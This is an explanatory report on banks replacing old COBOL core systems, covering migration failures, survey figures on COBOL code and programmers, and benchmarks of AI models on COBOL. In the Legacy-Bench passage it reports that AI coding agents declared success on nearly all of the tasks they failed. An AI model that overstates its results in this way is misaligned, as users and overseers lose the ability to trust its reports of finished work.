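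The account data was transferred intact on 22 April 2018, but the website, mobile app and telephone banking failed. All 550 branches had problems, and customers who couldn't get through on one channel overloaded the others. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for weeks, and fraudsters exploited the disruption. Compensation, fraud losses and other expenses cost the bank £330 million. In New Jersey two years later, people were likewise unable to reach records that were intact.

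#### A test on one data centre

TSB had two data centres that were both meant to handle live customers at the same time, an arrangement called active-active, so that either could take over if the other failed. This arrangement has to keep track of each customer across both centres, so a wrong setting may show up only when both are running. TSB planned to test them together, but in the weeks before the move, SABIS proposed testing only one. TSB's IT managers agreed informally, kept no record, and did not tell the board because they did not think the change was a risk. Wrong settings in the two centres then caused many of the failed log-ins.

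The functions that TSB had moved early also made it harder to test the rest realistically. Tech Monitor quotes a review by Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, which found that TSB and SABIS ran their performance tests on the live platform, where they had to protect services already in use. A bank that plans to move in stages needs a separate copy of the new platform for testing, or each stage will make the next one harder to test.

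The board's timetable left no room for a bad test result. On 10 April, the board approved the formal notice to Lloyds that committed TSB to leaving, a week before the last performance tests finished on 17 April. On 18 April, the directors considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead. In a letter on 5 April, SABIS had confirmed that it was ready, but the regulator found that parts of the letter stated intentions, not facts. None of the 22 risks TSB listed for the programme explicitly covered SABIS failing to do its job.

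Slaughter and May concluded that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. When TSB (2019) published the review, its statement included the points about supplier oversight and testing. TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, thought the review did not give the full picture. IBM had earlier found no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, but TSB objected that IBM had been there for only three days, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*.

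In December 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB £18.9 million, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. With a separate fine from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, the total was about £48 million, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The regulator also criticised the lack of detailed design documents for the new data centres, so TSB's new platform already lacked the kind of records whose absence people blame on the age of COBOL.

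If TSB did save £160 million a year, then £330 million is about two years of savings, and Lloyds could have supplied the old platform for six more years. On these figures, the bank could have come out ahead despite a terrible migration, but they leave out the price of building Proteo and any losses customers bore without compensation. Managers hurried because each month's delay cost about £13 million in expected savings, whereas nobody had a figure for the risk of going too early.

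### RBS: a disaster on the old system

Keeping an old system still involves risky changes, as RBS found in 2012. That June, its staff upgraded the software that scheduled the overnight batch run for RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank. When errors appeared, they removed the upgrade without first testing the removal, and the older version was incompatible with what the upgrade had left behind. Payments did not arrive and balances were wrong. The disruption affected more than 6.5 million customers in the UK and lasted into July at Ulster Bank. Britain's regulators fined the group £56 million in 2014 for failing to manage its IT risks properly.

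Batch systems recover slowly because each night's run starts from the balances the previous run produced. Suppose a run takes six hours and the bank has ten hours of computer time each night. If it loses four nights, it has 24 hours of missed work to run in order, with only four spare hours a night. Catching up takes six nights after staff fix the original fault.

The cause was a common one. In evidence to Parliament, TSB cited the Financial Conduct Authority's finding that IT changes were the most common cause of outages at financial firms in 2017 and 2018, at 20 per cent, ahead of cyber attacks at 18 per cent. A migration concentrates many changes in a short time, but a bank that keeps its old system still needs new schedulers, security patches and compilers. It will make some changes every month, with fewer and fewer people who know what those changes might break.

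### Postbank and Mizuho: trouble after the move

Deutsche Bank moved about 12 million Postbank customers to its own platform in four waves and finished in July 2023. It wanted to stop paying for two platforms and expected to save about €300 million a year. Moving customers in waves limited how many people any one technical fault could affect, but customer service could not keep up with the questions, errors and special cases that followed. Some customers could not get at money in accounts legally protected from creditors, and heirs waited for access to estates. In autumn 2023, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, ordered the bank to fix the problems and appointed a monitor to check that it did.

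Postbank's trouble resembles Wisconsin's in 2020, when cases that the computer couldn't finish piled up because there were too few people to handle them. A migration plan that covers only software and data can therefore miss the most likely bottleneck, which is staff. Every migration produces some odd cases, and with 12 million customers, even 1 per cent is 120,000 people who need an employee's help.

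Mizuho had better reasons than most banks to replace its core system. Three banks had merged to form it and joined their old systems together, and Mizuho had large system failures in 2002 and 2011. It spent more than ¥400 billion on a new system called MINORI and moved to it smoothly, in stages over about a year, finishing in July 2019. Then, on 28 February 2021, a one-off conversion of accounts to paperless passbooks ran on the same day as the month-end work and used up a memory area. Cash machines stopped and kept more than 5,000 customers' cards and passbooks. More outages followed throughout the year.

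Japan's Financial Services Agency traced the causes to how Mizuho ran MINORI. In its November 2021 order, the agency found that the bank had moved staff away and cut maintenance spending after the launch without properly considering what the system needed to stay stable. It also criticised the bank for undervaluing IT expertise and for a culture in which staff did not speak up when they should have.

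Mizuho had the newest core system of any large Japanese bank, but two years later it had too few people who knew how to run it. An organisation is most likely to lose this knowledge when it finishes a replacement, because the project ends for the hundreds of people who have just learned how everything works. In Naur's terms, the bank broke up the team that held the theory of the program. Banks have also let go people who understood their old systems. One COBOL programmer told Reuters in 2017 that his bank had laid him off in 2012 and brought him back as a contractor in 2014 to fix problems that the managers had not expected.

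| Bank | Change | Method | Money | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Old core to SAP, 2008–13 | Part by part | A$580m planned, at least A$1.1bn forecast later | Cost and undocumented old programs |
| TSB | Lloyds platform to Proteo, 2018 | Mostly a single cutover | £160m a year in expected savings, £330m in losses | Log-ins, branches and telephone service |
| Postbank | Own platform to Deutsche Bank's, finished 2023 | Four waves | €300m a year in expected savings | Customer service backlogs |
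| RBS | Kept its old core, upgraded the scheduler, 2012 | No migration | £56m in fines | Days of lost batch processing |
| Mizuho | Merged old cores to MINORI, finished 2019 | Stages over a year | More than ¥400bn spent | Outages after the bank moved skilled staff away |

### Replacing one function at a time

Of the five, TSB is the clearest example of the risk of moving all customers at once. If it had moved 1 per cent of its customers first, the wrong settings in its data centres would have affected 52,000 people instead of millions, and staff could have helped them by telephone.

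A cautious bank can go further than moving customers in groups and replace the software one function at a time, perhaps starting with interest on savings accounts. Programmers put a small program called a routing layer in front of the old core. It receives every request and sends it to either the old system or the new one, and at first it sends everything to the old one. The programmers then write the new interest function and run it on copies of the same inputs, while customers still receive the old system's results. Every night, a comparison program lists the accounts where the two results differ. Somebody investigates each kind of difference and either corrects the new code or decides that the old result was wrong.

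Once the differences are gone or explained, the router sends a small group of real accounts to the new function, and the old one keeps calculating in the background as a check. If something goes wrong, the bank changes the routing back. When every account has used the new function for long enough to cover rare events such as a year end, the programmers delete the old code and start on the next function. If they skip the deletion, the bank will end up maintaining two systems.

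Replacing one function at a time lets a bank stop at any point with a working system. Like the pilot in the earlier worked example, each step also gives managers better information about how hard the rest will be. But the bank has to be able to separate one function from the others, and in a core where hundreds of programs share copybooks, finding where to separate them may be most of the work. AI tools that read or translate COBOL may reduce that work, but the bank would still have to compare the results of the old and new systems.

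### Why two ledgers are expensive

Parallel running means operating the old and new systems side by side on the same work. For something like a report, this takes little more than a second computer. Accounts are harder because a customer has only one true balance, which must match in both systems every night.

Harmless differences in rounding can make the old and new programs disagree on many accounts. An account with £2,498.80 that earns 3 per cent a year earns £0.205381 a day. Suppose the old program keeps four decimal places of each day's interest and cuts off the rest, and the new one keeps five. After 30 days, the old program has £6.159 and pays £6.15, while the new one has £6.1614 and pays £6.16. On average, the extra decimal place adds 0.135 pence a month, so the two programs will pay amounts that differ by a penny on about 13.5 per cent of accounts. A bank with ten million such accounts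 would find 1.35 million differences at the first month end.

The staff could tell the comparison program to ignore differences of a penny. That hides these differences, but also any real fault that costs customers a penny each. Or they could make the new program cut off at four places too, which keeps an old programmer's choice for another generation. Either is reasonable, but someone has to notice the pattern, trace it and decide. If only 0.1 per cent of the ten million accounts differed each night for no obvious reason, and each took ten minutes to check, the bank would need about 208 people working full time. Parallel running is practical only if the staff can sort differences by cause instead of by account.

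Some differences between the old and new systems' outputs are improvements that the bank is paying for. If a customer with £100 pays a £120 bill in the morning and receives a £500 salary at noon, an overnight batch run that posts incoming money first ends the day at £480 without the account ever being overdrawn. A real-time system processes the bill before the salary arrives, when the customer can't cover it, and may refuse the payment or charge a fee. Commonwealth Bank changed systems largely to get real-time processing, so it could not have tested the new system by requiring identical outputs in cases like this.

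While customers are split between the systems, payments also have to cross from one to the other. If a customer on the new core pays £50 to someone on the old one, the new core moves £50 from her account to a holding account, and the old core later pays the recipient from there. The holding account should return to zero every night. If it doesn't, staff have to find the stuck payments before the next run begins. Each extra stage of the migration means more nights of this work.

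While the old and new systems overlap, the bank also pays for two platforms and two teams, and has to make every tax or regulatory change twice. TSB would have needed Lloyds, a competitor, to cooperate throughout the overlap. A single cutover avoids all of this, which is why sensible managers choose it, but the bank loses more if the cutover fails. That loss grows with the number of customers who move at once, so the trade-off is worse for banks with many customers.

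### A single cutover that worked

Commonwealth Bank has since needed to replace its SAP core. Although the software was new, the core still ran on a mainframe until the bank moved it to Amazon's cloud in October 2025, according to iTnews' *How CBA unlocked 90 percent of its customer and transaction data*. That was roughly 15 years after the first move, half the 30-year life assumed in the earlier worked example.

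This time the bank switched in a single cutover. According to Commonwealth Bank's *Align, focus and believe* (2026), the work took 18 months after several years of study, and the core supports 16 million accounts. The team planned three dress rehearsals and did five, and 54 crews took part in testing. AWS, the Amazon company that hosts the new system, says the crews completed 8,000 end-to-end tests. The bank allowed eight hours for the final switch, where organisations of similar size had needed more than 30. The core was fully offline for three hours, but customers could still log in, see their accounts and make some payments while it was down.

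Both accounts come from organisations that want to look good, and the bank's omits the cost. They describe a team that found problems in rehearsal and added more rehearsals, which is nearly the opposite of what TSB did. The task was also easier in one important way, because the bank moved to a newer version of the same supplier's software. It had already paid to find out what its old undocumented programs did, between 2008 and 2013.

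### What the case reports leave out

These five cases can't provide a failure rate, because the cases people can read about are not a fair sample of the cases that happened. Researchers call this the selection problem. People write long reports about disasters. TSB's migration led to a law firm's review, an IBM assessment, two regulators' notices and evidence to Parliament because millions of customers suffered. If the weekend had gone well, there would have been only a press release.

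Abandoned projects are the easiest to miss. The Australian bank Suncorp spent years building a new core on Oracle software to replace Hogan, a mainframe system. For a while it ran loans on Oracle and deposits on Hogan, according to iTnews' *Suncorp confirms transactions still stuck on Hogan*. It later gave up on moving the deposits, wrote off A$90 million and kept Hogan as its official record. Managers said that connecting new services to the old core would be cheaper and less risky than replacing it, according to iTnews' *Hogan to endure at Suncorp after Oracle core flop*. No customer lost access to an account, so there was no inquiry. Outsiders know about the abandoned project mainly because Suncorp had to tell its investors about the write-off.

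Other banks decide not to replace their core systems. ANZ, a much larger Australian bank, also ran on Hogan, and its chief information officer, Scott Collary, said there was "no compelling business case" for changing it. In iTnews' *Core banking overhaul still off the agenda at ANZ Bank*, he said the bank was launching Apple Pay and other new services without touching the core. He was defending his own decision, and ANZ had just signed an A$450 million agreement with IBM. Still, a bank has good reason to keep a core that doesn't slow it down. If banks like ANZ keep theirs, the banks that do replace their systems will tend to be those with more to gain or a better chance of success.

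Some invented numbers show how misleading the reports could be. Suppose 40 banks try to replace their old cores. Thirty succeed, six give up quietly and four fail in public, so the true failure rate is 10 in 40, or 25 per cent. Regulators' reports would show four attempts, all failures, while software companies' case studies might show a dozen attempts and no failures. Collecting more reports of either kind would not correct the error.

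The cases are still good evidence of how failures happen, since the TSB documents trace specific log-in faults to a skipped test. Measuring how often projects fail would require a list of projects drawn up as they began. Bank supervisors could compile one, because they can learn of projects early. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned TSB at the outset about the danger to its reputation, more than two years before the weekend when the programme went wrong.

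## What surveys say about COBOL code and its programmers

Surveys should give a fairer picture than case reports because they can reach organisations whose projects never made the news. However, most of the COBOL figures that journalists and researchers repeat come from companies that sell to COBOL users, and some are decades old.

### 220 billion lines

This figure is older than the 2017 Reuters story that writers often credit for it, as Salussolia does in *COBOL Trends*, a post for the mainframe software company BMC. Coding Horror's blog post *COBOL* quoted it around 2009. COBOLworx, a COBOL specialist, traces it to work done for Micro Focus, which sells COBOL compilers and tools.

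The data may be even older. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022), the pollster's account of a later project for Micro Focus, says the estimate in circulation until then rested on data from the mid-1990s. An anonymous contributor to Slashdot's *Are We Overestimating the Number of COBOL Transactions Each Day?* (2021) traced a figure of 200 billion lines to a 1997 survey by the research firm DataPro. The survey covered only 421 companies, all mainframe owners, and somebody then scaled up the answers to the whole world. An anonymous post is weak evidence, but the survey date it gives roughly matches Vanson Bourne's.

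The passage that Coding Horror quotes gives another reason to believe the story. In that passage, 220 billion lines of COBOL make up about 80 per cent of the world's actively used code, which would leave 55 billion lines for every other language. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions alone runs a billion lines in more than 90 languages, according to The Stack. The 80 per cent figure is much easier to believe as a share of the code on mainframes, which is all that a survey of mainframe owners could measure.

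### 800 billion lines

Micro Focus wanted a newer estimate of how much COBOL exists, and the pollster Vanson Bourne reports that the company saw this as an opportunity to "own" the COBOL space. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) describes the survey method. Mortimer worked for Vanson Bourne and Airey for Micro Focus.

The pollster surveyed 1,104 people in just under 50 countries. About a quarter worked in finance and only 7 per cent in government. Respondents estimated how many lines of COBOL their organisation had in production on its two main platforms, allowing for duplicates, and rated their confidence in the estimate. The pollster adjusted the answers for that confidence, then weighted them by the size of the market for each COBOL platform, using estimates from Micro Focus. This gave a total of 775 to 850 billion lines, about 83 per cent of them on z/OS,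 IBM's main mainframe operating system.

Of those who answered, 86 per cent were very or fairly confident in their estimates. Among those who were not very confident, 62 per cent still thought their estimates were within 10 per cent of the truth, which is hard to take seriously. The market sizes are a bigger worry, because the presentation omits them and any error in them carries into the total, however careful the respondents were.

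Nearly all of the gap between the 2017 figure of 220 billion lines and the new total of 800 billion must come from the different methods, although The Stack took the new total as a sign that COBOL was growing, "up massively" from 2017. The older figure came with an estimate of 1.5 billion new lines a year, and at that rate COBOL would need nearly 390 years to add 580 billion lines. The new total is also hard to reconcile with Micro Focus's own surveys. The average code base in its 2020 survey was 9.9 million lines, according to a TechRadar report in Slashdot's *Many Businesses Still Love COBOL*, so 800 billion lines would require about 81,000 organisations with code bases of that size.

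Counts by individual owners are more reliable than worldwide estimates. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) cites 343 million lines at the Bank of New York Mellon and 60 million at the Social Security Administration, about 0.4 billion together. The software company OpenText, which had acquired Micro Focus, gave Fortune (2023) a worldwide range of 220 to 800 billion lines, roughly 550 to 2,000 times as much. The total is certainly in the billions and probably far larger, but nobody has good grounds for choosing a number within OpenText's range.

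### Cash machines and banks

The Slashdot contributor also traces the claim that COBOL handles 95 per cent of ATM transactions to the 1997 survey. On this account, the survey counted companies rather than transactions, and 95 per cent of card-processing companies with mainframes used them for the job. With so few respondents, that may have meant 19 companies out of 20.

IBM, which sells mainframes, repeats the figure, and TechChannel, a trade publication, lists it without a source. *CoSTAR* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a research paper on AI summaries of COBOL code, presents it as a current fact alongside the 800 billion lines. Increment was more careful, attributing it to companies involved in keeping COBOL systems working.

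Writers use the 43 per cent figure for different things. Salussolia applies it to "banking systems". Increment reports that over 40 per cent of banks use COBOL as the foundation of their systems. IBM puts the share at over 40 per cent of online banking systems, and Marketplace's *The 65-year-old computer system at the heart of American business* (2024) puts it at over 40 per cent of US banking systems. The share of banks that use COBOL can be much larger than the share of banking systems that do. Royal Bank of Scotland, for example, had more than 3,000 systems and applications, according to Skinner's *What a load of COBOLx* (2017). If only its core ran on COBOL, it would count as a COBOL bank, but COBOL would account for a tiny fraction of its systems.

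None of these writers explains how the 43 per cent figure was calculated. Copying also introduces errors. IBM puts the daily commerce that passes through COBOL at $3 billion, while Reuters had $3 trillion. Many large banks still depend on COBOL for their core accounts, as the previous section's cases also suggest, but the percentage is uncertain.

### What practitioners value

Academic researchers have asked more about what old code is like to work with than about how much of it exists. For *Industrial Perception of Legacy Software Systems and Their Modernization* (2014), Batlajery, Khadka and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with an average of 19 years of experience. The practitioners came from 22 organisations in the Netherlands, including banks, insurers, government bodies and a flower auction. The researchers then checked their findings with an online survey, which drew 198 responses,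 176 of them from people who had worked with legacy systems.

These practitioners valued legacy systems as business-critical, reliable, fast and proven, whereas academic work tended to treat them as a problem. Most interviewees described them as core systems that had worked correctly for decades. The practitioners also wanted to change these systems. In the survey, 85 per cent rated wanting more flexibility as a strong or very strong reason to modernise, and 59 per cent said the same of a lack of experts or documentation.

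The study covered old systems in general, not just COBOL. More than half of the interviewees did not think a system's programming language determines whether it is legacy, while survey respondents were split about evenly.

Ciborowska, Chakarov and Pandita (2021), in *Contemporary COBOL*, surveyed 30 COBOL programmers and 74 who used newer languages such as Java and Python. They asked which defects the programmers encountered most often and which were hardest to fix. Both groups often encountered logic errors and problems with input data. Input data was among the hardest problems for 64 per cent of the COBOL programmers and 14 per cent of the others. Logic errors were among the hardest for 54 and 27 per cent respectively.

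The COBOL programmers blamed poor tools and the difficulty of reproducing a fault outside the live system. They also said they rarely knew the entire process that a program belonged to. They preferred to start on a new fault by recalling a similar one that someone had already fixed, whereas the other programmers preferred to look for simple steps that reproduced the new fault. Some of the COBOL programmers' employers keep databases of past defects for this reason. A COBOL programmer who joins a team therefore lacks the knowledge of earlier faults that the team relies on first.

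The percentages are rough because the study included only 30 COBOL programmers. Two of the three researchers worked for Phase Change Software and recruited participants partly through its mailing list, and the paper recommends better tools for COBOL. The study is therefore not fully independent, though it is more independent than the line counts.

### Is there a shortage of COBOL programmers?

Skinner reports that in a 2012 Computerworld survey of IT professionals, 46 per cent saw a growing shortage of COBOL programmers and half put the average age of their COBOL staff at 45 or over. Fujitsu's *What's the future for COBOL?* (2020) gives a sample of more than 350 people for what appears to be the same survey. An average age of 45 is not alarming, but a programmer who was 45 in 2012 is 59 now.

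The 2021 defect study gives the best recent hint about the age of COBOL programmers. Its COBOL programmers had an average of 22.3 years of professional experience, compared with 9.8 for the others. The sample was small, but the true average for COBOL programmers is unlikely to be below 17 years. One respondent had been programming for 60 years and the least experienced COBOL programmer for four, so new people still enter the field.

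Kyndryl, which sells mainframe services, surveyed 500 people for its 2025 report on mainframe modernisation. Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI speeds up mainframe modernisation, but human experts remain key* gives results on respondents' plans but not on the ages of staff. Only one respondent planned to leave the mainframe entirely, although 98 per cent were moving some applications off it. A Kyndryl manager said there was a persistent shortage of mainframe skills, which may be true, but the company profits when customers believe it.

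Employers can train more COBOL programmers. IBM told Reuters in 2017 that it had trained more than 180,000 developers in 12 years, or about 15,000 a year. Accenture was coaching hundreds of COBOL programmers a year in India and the Philippines, according to Slashdot's *Do You Know Cobol?*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Micro Focus estimated that about 2 million people worked with COBOL worldwide, though probably only a small proportion of them wrote or changed code, according to Increment. Even if only a tenth of them were programmers, there would be about 200,000, which is hard to call a small number.

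If COBOL programmers were very scarce, employers would have to pay them more than other programmers. The Stack looked at vacancies when the 800 billion figure came out and judged COBOL salaries no better or worse than those for similar jobs in other languages, citing a post at the Department for Work and Pensions that paid £35,000 to £55,000. This is weak evidence, because the check was quick and public employers may not be free to raise pay. Increment reported anecdotes of higher pay for new mainframe programmers. The US Office of Personnel Management predicted in 2014 that its costs would rise by 10 to 15 per cent a year as its experts retired, a rate that would double those costs in five to seven years.

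Experienced specialists could earn more than $100 an hour, according to the Reuters story in Firstpost. Banks found them through former employees and what an Accenture executive called a "black book" of contacts. Bill Hinshaw, the founder of COBOL Cowboys, said that callers were nice because "they have a problem only you can fix". An employer who needed only COBOL skills could hire someone IBM or Accenture had trained. Paying extra for a particular retiree makes more sense if the employer needs knowledge of a particular system. This limited pay evidence fits a loss of system knowledge better than a general shortage of COBOL programmers.

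### What training can't replace

Training can fix a shortage of COBOL skills within months. Marilyn Zeppetelli, who taught mainframe subjects at Marist College in New York State, told Increment that students who knew several languages could usually adjust to COBOL. The mainframe's own tools and procedures may take longer to learn. Mark Cresswell of LzLabs told The Stack that these mainframe skills were the ones in short supply, and that any self-respecting programmer could pick up COBOL. His company sells software for moving programs off mainframes, so he had a reason to blame the machine rather than the language, but no reason to play down the overall skills shortage.

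Knowledge of a particular system is harder to replace than COBOL skills. In 2012, David Brown, who was responsible for the Bank of New York Mellon's COBOL, was concerned about finding programmers. But according to Computerworld's *Brain drain*, he worried more about failing to pass on what his retiring staff understood about the bank's 112,500 programs. The programs average about 3,000 lines, so any competent person could learn one. But with a hypothetical 500 programmers, each would have to know 225 programs, or nearly 700,000 lines, and how they affect everyone else's. The bank could therefore fill every vacancy and still have programs that nobody on its staff had read.

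The claim that few living programmers understand these systems is therefore wrong if it means that few people can read COBOL. It is probably right about many individual systems, but any system an organisation wrote for itself, in any language, has only a few people who understand it well. Old COBOL systems are unusual because so many of their experts have retired or are about to. No survey described here measured how many systems have lost all their experts.

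### People and organisations the surveys miss

All of these surveys reached people who were still involved with old systems. Batlajery and colleagues advertised theirs in LinkedIn groups such as Mainframe Experts Network, and an earlier Vanson Bourne poll sampled what Micro Focus (2020) called its "COBOL community". Organisations that had replaced their COBOL and lost interest would seldom have answered. This makes it less impressive that 92 per cent of respondents in the 2022 survey called their COBOL applications strategic, or that more than four in five expected COBOL to outlast their careers.

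The surveys also tend to miss people who left, including the programmers Hicks described states laying off. They could best say what a team no longer knows, and they might also be more optimistic than their former employers. Jay Moseley, a retired bank programmer, told DW that with COBOL you can pick up something written 40 years ago and work out "pretty much what they were doing and why". But he learned the trade alongside people who wrote such code, and may not notice how much of the "why" he already knew.

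Employers have reasons to hide what they don't know about their own systems. A bank that admitted nobody understood its ledger software would alarm its customers and regulator. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but an IT manager may still be reluctant to report a failure that is partly his own.

Staff may also not realise that they have lost their knowledge of a system. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes a project to modernise several related systems, not necessarily written in COBOL, in different countries. The researchers drew up the requirements with the organisation's staff, then asked them which requirements the old system already met. Their answers conflicted substantially. Each of them could have sincerely told a pollster that they understood the system, and the conflict appeared only when the researchers asked what it did.

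## How well AI models read, repair and translate COBOL

An AI model can read every program an organisation owns, including those that none of its staff have opened for years. In February 2026 Anthropic published a post on how its coding agent, Claude Code, could automate much of the analysis of old COBOL that organisations had paid consultants to do. IBM's shares fell, and Interesting Engineering's newsletter *The Invisible Codebase* later called Anthropic's article "the post that moved markets". IBM responded that the value lies in the mainframe platform, not in COBOL.

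Anthropic earns money when agents read code, and IBM earns money when programs stay on its machines, so each had a commercial interest in its claim. But the two claims are compatible. Anthropic's was about the cost of finding out what old programs do, which Commonwealth Bank still had to pay after buying a finished replacement. IBM's was about what customers need once they know what the programs do. According to Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026), IBM's position is that modernising also involves integration, data and security, and that changing the language is only one of the options.

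IBM sells watsonx Code Assistant for Z, which uses AI models tuned for mainframe languages to translate COBOL into Java. IBM presumably doesn't mind customers leaving COBOL if the Java then runs on its mainframes. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025), an IBM paper, describes the system the company built to run the translator on benchmarks and grade each result.

If Anthropic is right, cheaper analysis would raise p, the chance that a replacement project succeeds. The earlier worked example showed that whether a project is worth starting can depend on p. The size of the increase depends on how well the models handle COBOL, and they are not equally good at reading, repairing and translating it.

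### Reading and writing

Most COBOL belongs to organisations that don't publish it, so models have much less of it to learn from than Python or JavaScript. In 2024 the start-up Bloop adapted 146 short Python exercises into a COBOL test called COBOLEval. According to Silicon's *Quel LLM pour coder en cobol ?*, each exercise had about six tests, and a model had to pass all of them to solve it. GPT-4 solved 8.9 per cent of the exercises, and fewer than half of its answers compiled. The best model, which Bloop had trained specially for COBOL, solved 10.3 per cent. In *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*, Bloop stressed that COBOL's data types are very different from those of modern languages, since a programmer has to fix the number of characters in each field in advance.

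Those scores are now only of historical interest. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* introduced a much harder test, MultiLangBench. A model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, and each engine has to give the same answers as SQLite, a widely used database program. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4 per cent of the tests on average and 72.1 per cent in COBOL, its worst language, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e COBOL*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had managed 10.9 per cent in COBOL. No bank would write a database engine in COBOL, so the test is a poor measure of bank work, but it shows that models can now write long COBOL programs that mostly work.

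Reading COBOL seems to have been easier for models all along. In January 2026 a small lab, Kalmantic, released a test in which models write documentation for 200 real COBOL programs. The test checks the documentation's statements about how each program behaves by running the original program. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both already old by then, scored between 86 and 90 per cent, and specialised COBOL tools scored 88 to 92 per cent. Scores fell by at most 9 per cent on the more complex programs.

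The result comes from one small lab. A method that starts from statements in the documentation is better at catching false statements than omissions, and it checks only what a program does, not why. An agent can therefore recover, at low cost, the system knowledge that is in the code, which is a large part of what consultants charge for, but not reasons that nobody wrote into the program.

### Repairs that look right

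Factory, a company that sells a coding agent called Droid, tested repairs as well as new code and translation. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) describes the tests, which comprise several hundred tasks in six old language families, 46 per cent of them in COBOL. For each task, the agent receives written instructions and the files it needs, and hidden tests check the result.

The 12 combinations of model and agent passed between 16.9 and 42.5 per cent of the tasks, although the same models scored over 70 per cent on two popular tests built around modern software. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest COBOL score, at 34.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest among the leading models, at 18.1 per cent. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

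Tchourakov and colleagues blame the lack of error messages. When a Java program fails, it usually stops and reports the line where it failed, so an agent can try again. A COBOL program with a wrong field size keeps running and writes plausible numbers. In one payroll task, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, and the error carried into the totals. The program still passed 24 of its 29 tests.

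In 97 per cent of the failures, the agent had concluded that it had solved the task. If an agent with a pass rate of 34.8 per cent declared success every time it was right and 97 per cent of the time it was wrong, it would declare success on about 98 per cent of the COBOL tasks, and about 36 per cent of those declarations would be correct. A user would therefore learn almost nothing from the agent's claim that it had finished a job.

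Using AI agents' confidence to decide which extracted rules people should check is a popular idea, but it is unsafe if agents are confident in nearly all of their mistakes. *The Invisible Codebase*, which describes an experiment with several agents on an invented COBOL system, recommends that agents tag each rule with their confidence in it, so that people need to check only the doubtful ones. Accurate tags would save a lot of time, but inaccurate ones could lead people to skip the rules that most need checking. Tags that record evidence, such as "the statute and the code agree", would be safer.

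The agents were still best at repairs. Across all six language families, they succeeded about twice as often at fixing bugs as at adding features, and about twice as often at adding features as at translating programs into another language. They rarely succeeded in translating COBOL, but did much better at translating Fortran, a language for scientific computing, into C++.

Factory has a commercial interest in some of these findings. It says its agent, Droid, consistently beats the model makers' own agents when both use the same model. The ranking in Factory's *Legacy Bench* (2026) supports this, but Droid leads by only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. The low COBOL scores are more believable, because a company that sells agents gains little from making them look weak. But those scores are for models from spring 2026, and newer ones have since done far better on other tests.

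### Translation scores

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs the most detailed public third-party test of code translation. Its *Code Migration* (2026) gave models 40 working programs to rebuild in another language. Thirty were command-line tools in modern languages, which each model had to translate into four others. The other ten were COBOL programs to translate into Java, some open source and some written for the test. They included batch jobs, terminal screens and stored records.

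The model works without an internet connection and submits a new program, which Vals AI grades on hidden tests. A separate checker first gives zero to any submission that secretly calls the original program, contains copied answers or is still written in the source language. On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best overall score in version 1.0 of the benchmark, 69.83 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

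Vals AI's page gives no separate COBOL score, but it can be worked out. Every source program counts equally, so the 30 tools have three times the weight of the ten COBOL programs, and

COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × average score on the tools

For Sonnet 5.5, this gives 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8, or about 70. The published averages are rounded, so the results are accurate to about 0.2 points.

| Model | Modern tools | Overall | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
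|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.83 | 70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.5 | 65.12 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.2 | 52.92 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.1 | 44.57 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 17.4 | 30.56 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.8 | 54.61 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.10 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.1 | 55.06 | 40 |

Models of very different strength reach the same COBOL score. Of the 79 models, 25 score within 0.2 points of 70, and none scores higher. Each COBOL program is worth ten points, so these models most likely passed every test on seven programs and none on the other three. The tests for those three were probably impossible to pass, perhaps because they required something nobody could infer from the source code, since the best models would otherwise have passed at least a few. The other seven programs were easy enough for a model that could hardly translate the modern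 tools.

The version 1.0 figures therefore can't rank the best models on COBOL, but they suggest that moderately sized, self-contained COBOL programs have become easy to translate, even for cheap models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also comes out at 70, cost an average of $0.94 per translation across the whole test, compared with $46.40 for Sonnet 5.5.

Vals AI has since replaced the test with version 1.1, which has revised test suites and runs the models in a different agent harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Vals AI reports 86.88 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, 81.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.58 for GPT-6 Astra. The same models scored between 66 and 70 per cent on version 1.0, so the rise of 13 to 17 points came from the new tests and harness. A bank comparing its options by these scores needs to know which version they come from.

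OpenAI's October post also included a test of translating COBOL into C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. According to DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT artık eski yazılımları modern hale getirebiliyor*, a translation counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test, including comparisons with the original program's output. Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol got 97.9 per cent right when set to reason at length and 86.6 per cent at a low reasoning setting. IT之家's *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%* gives 5.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

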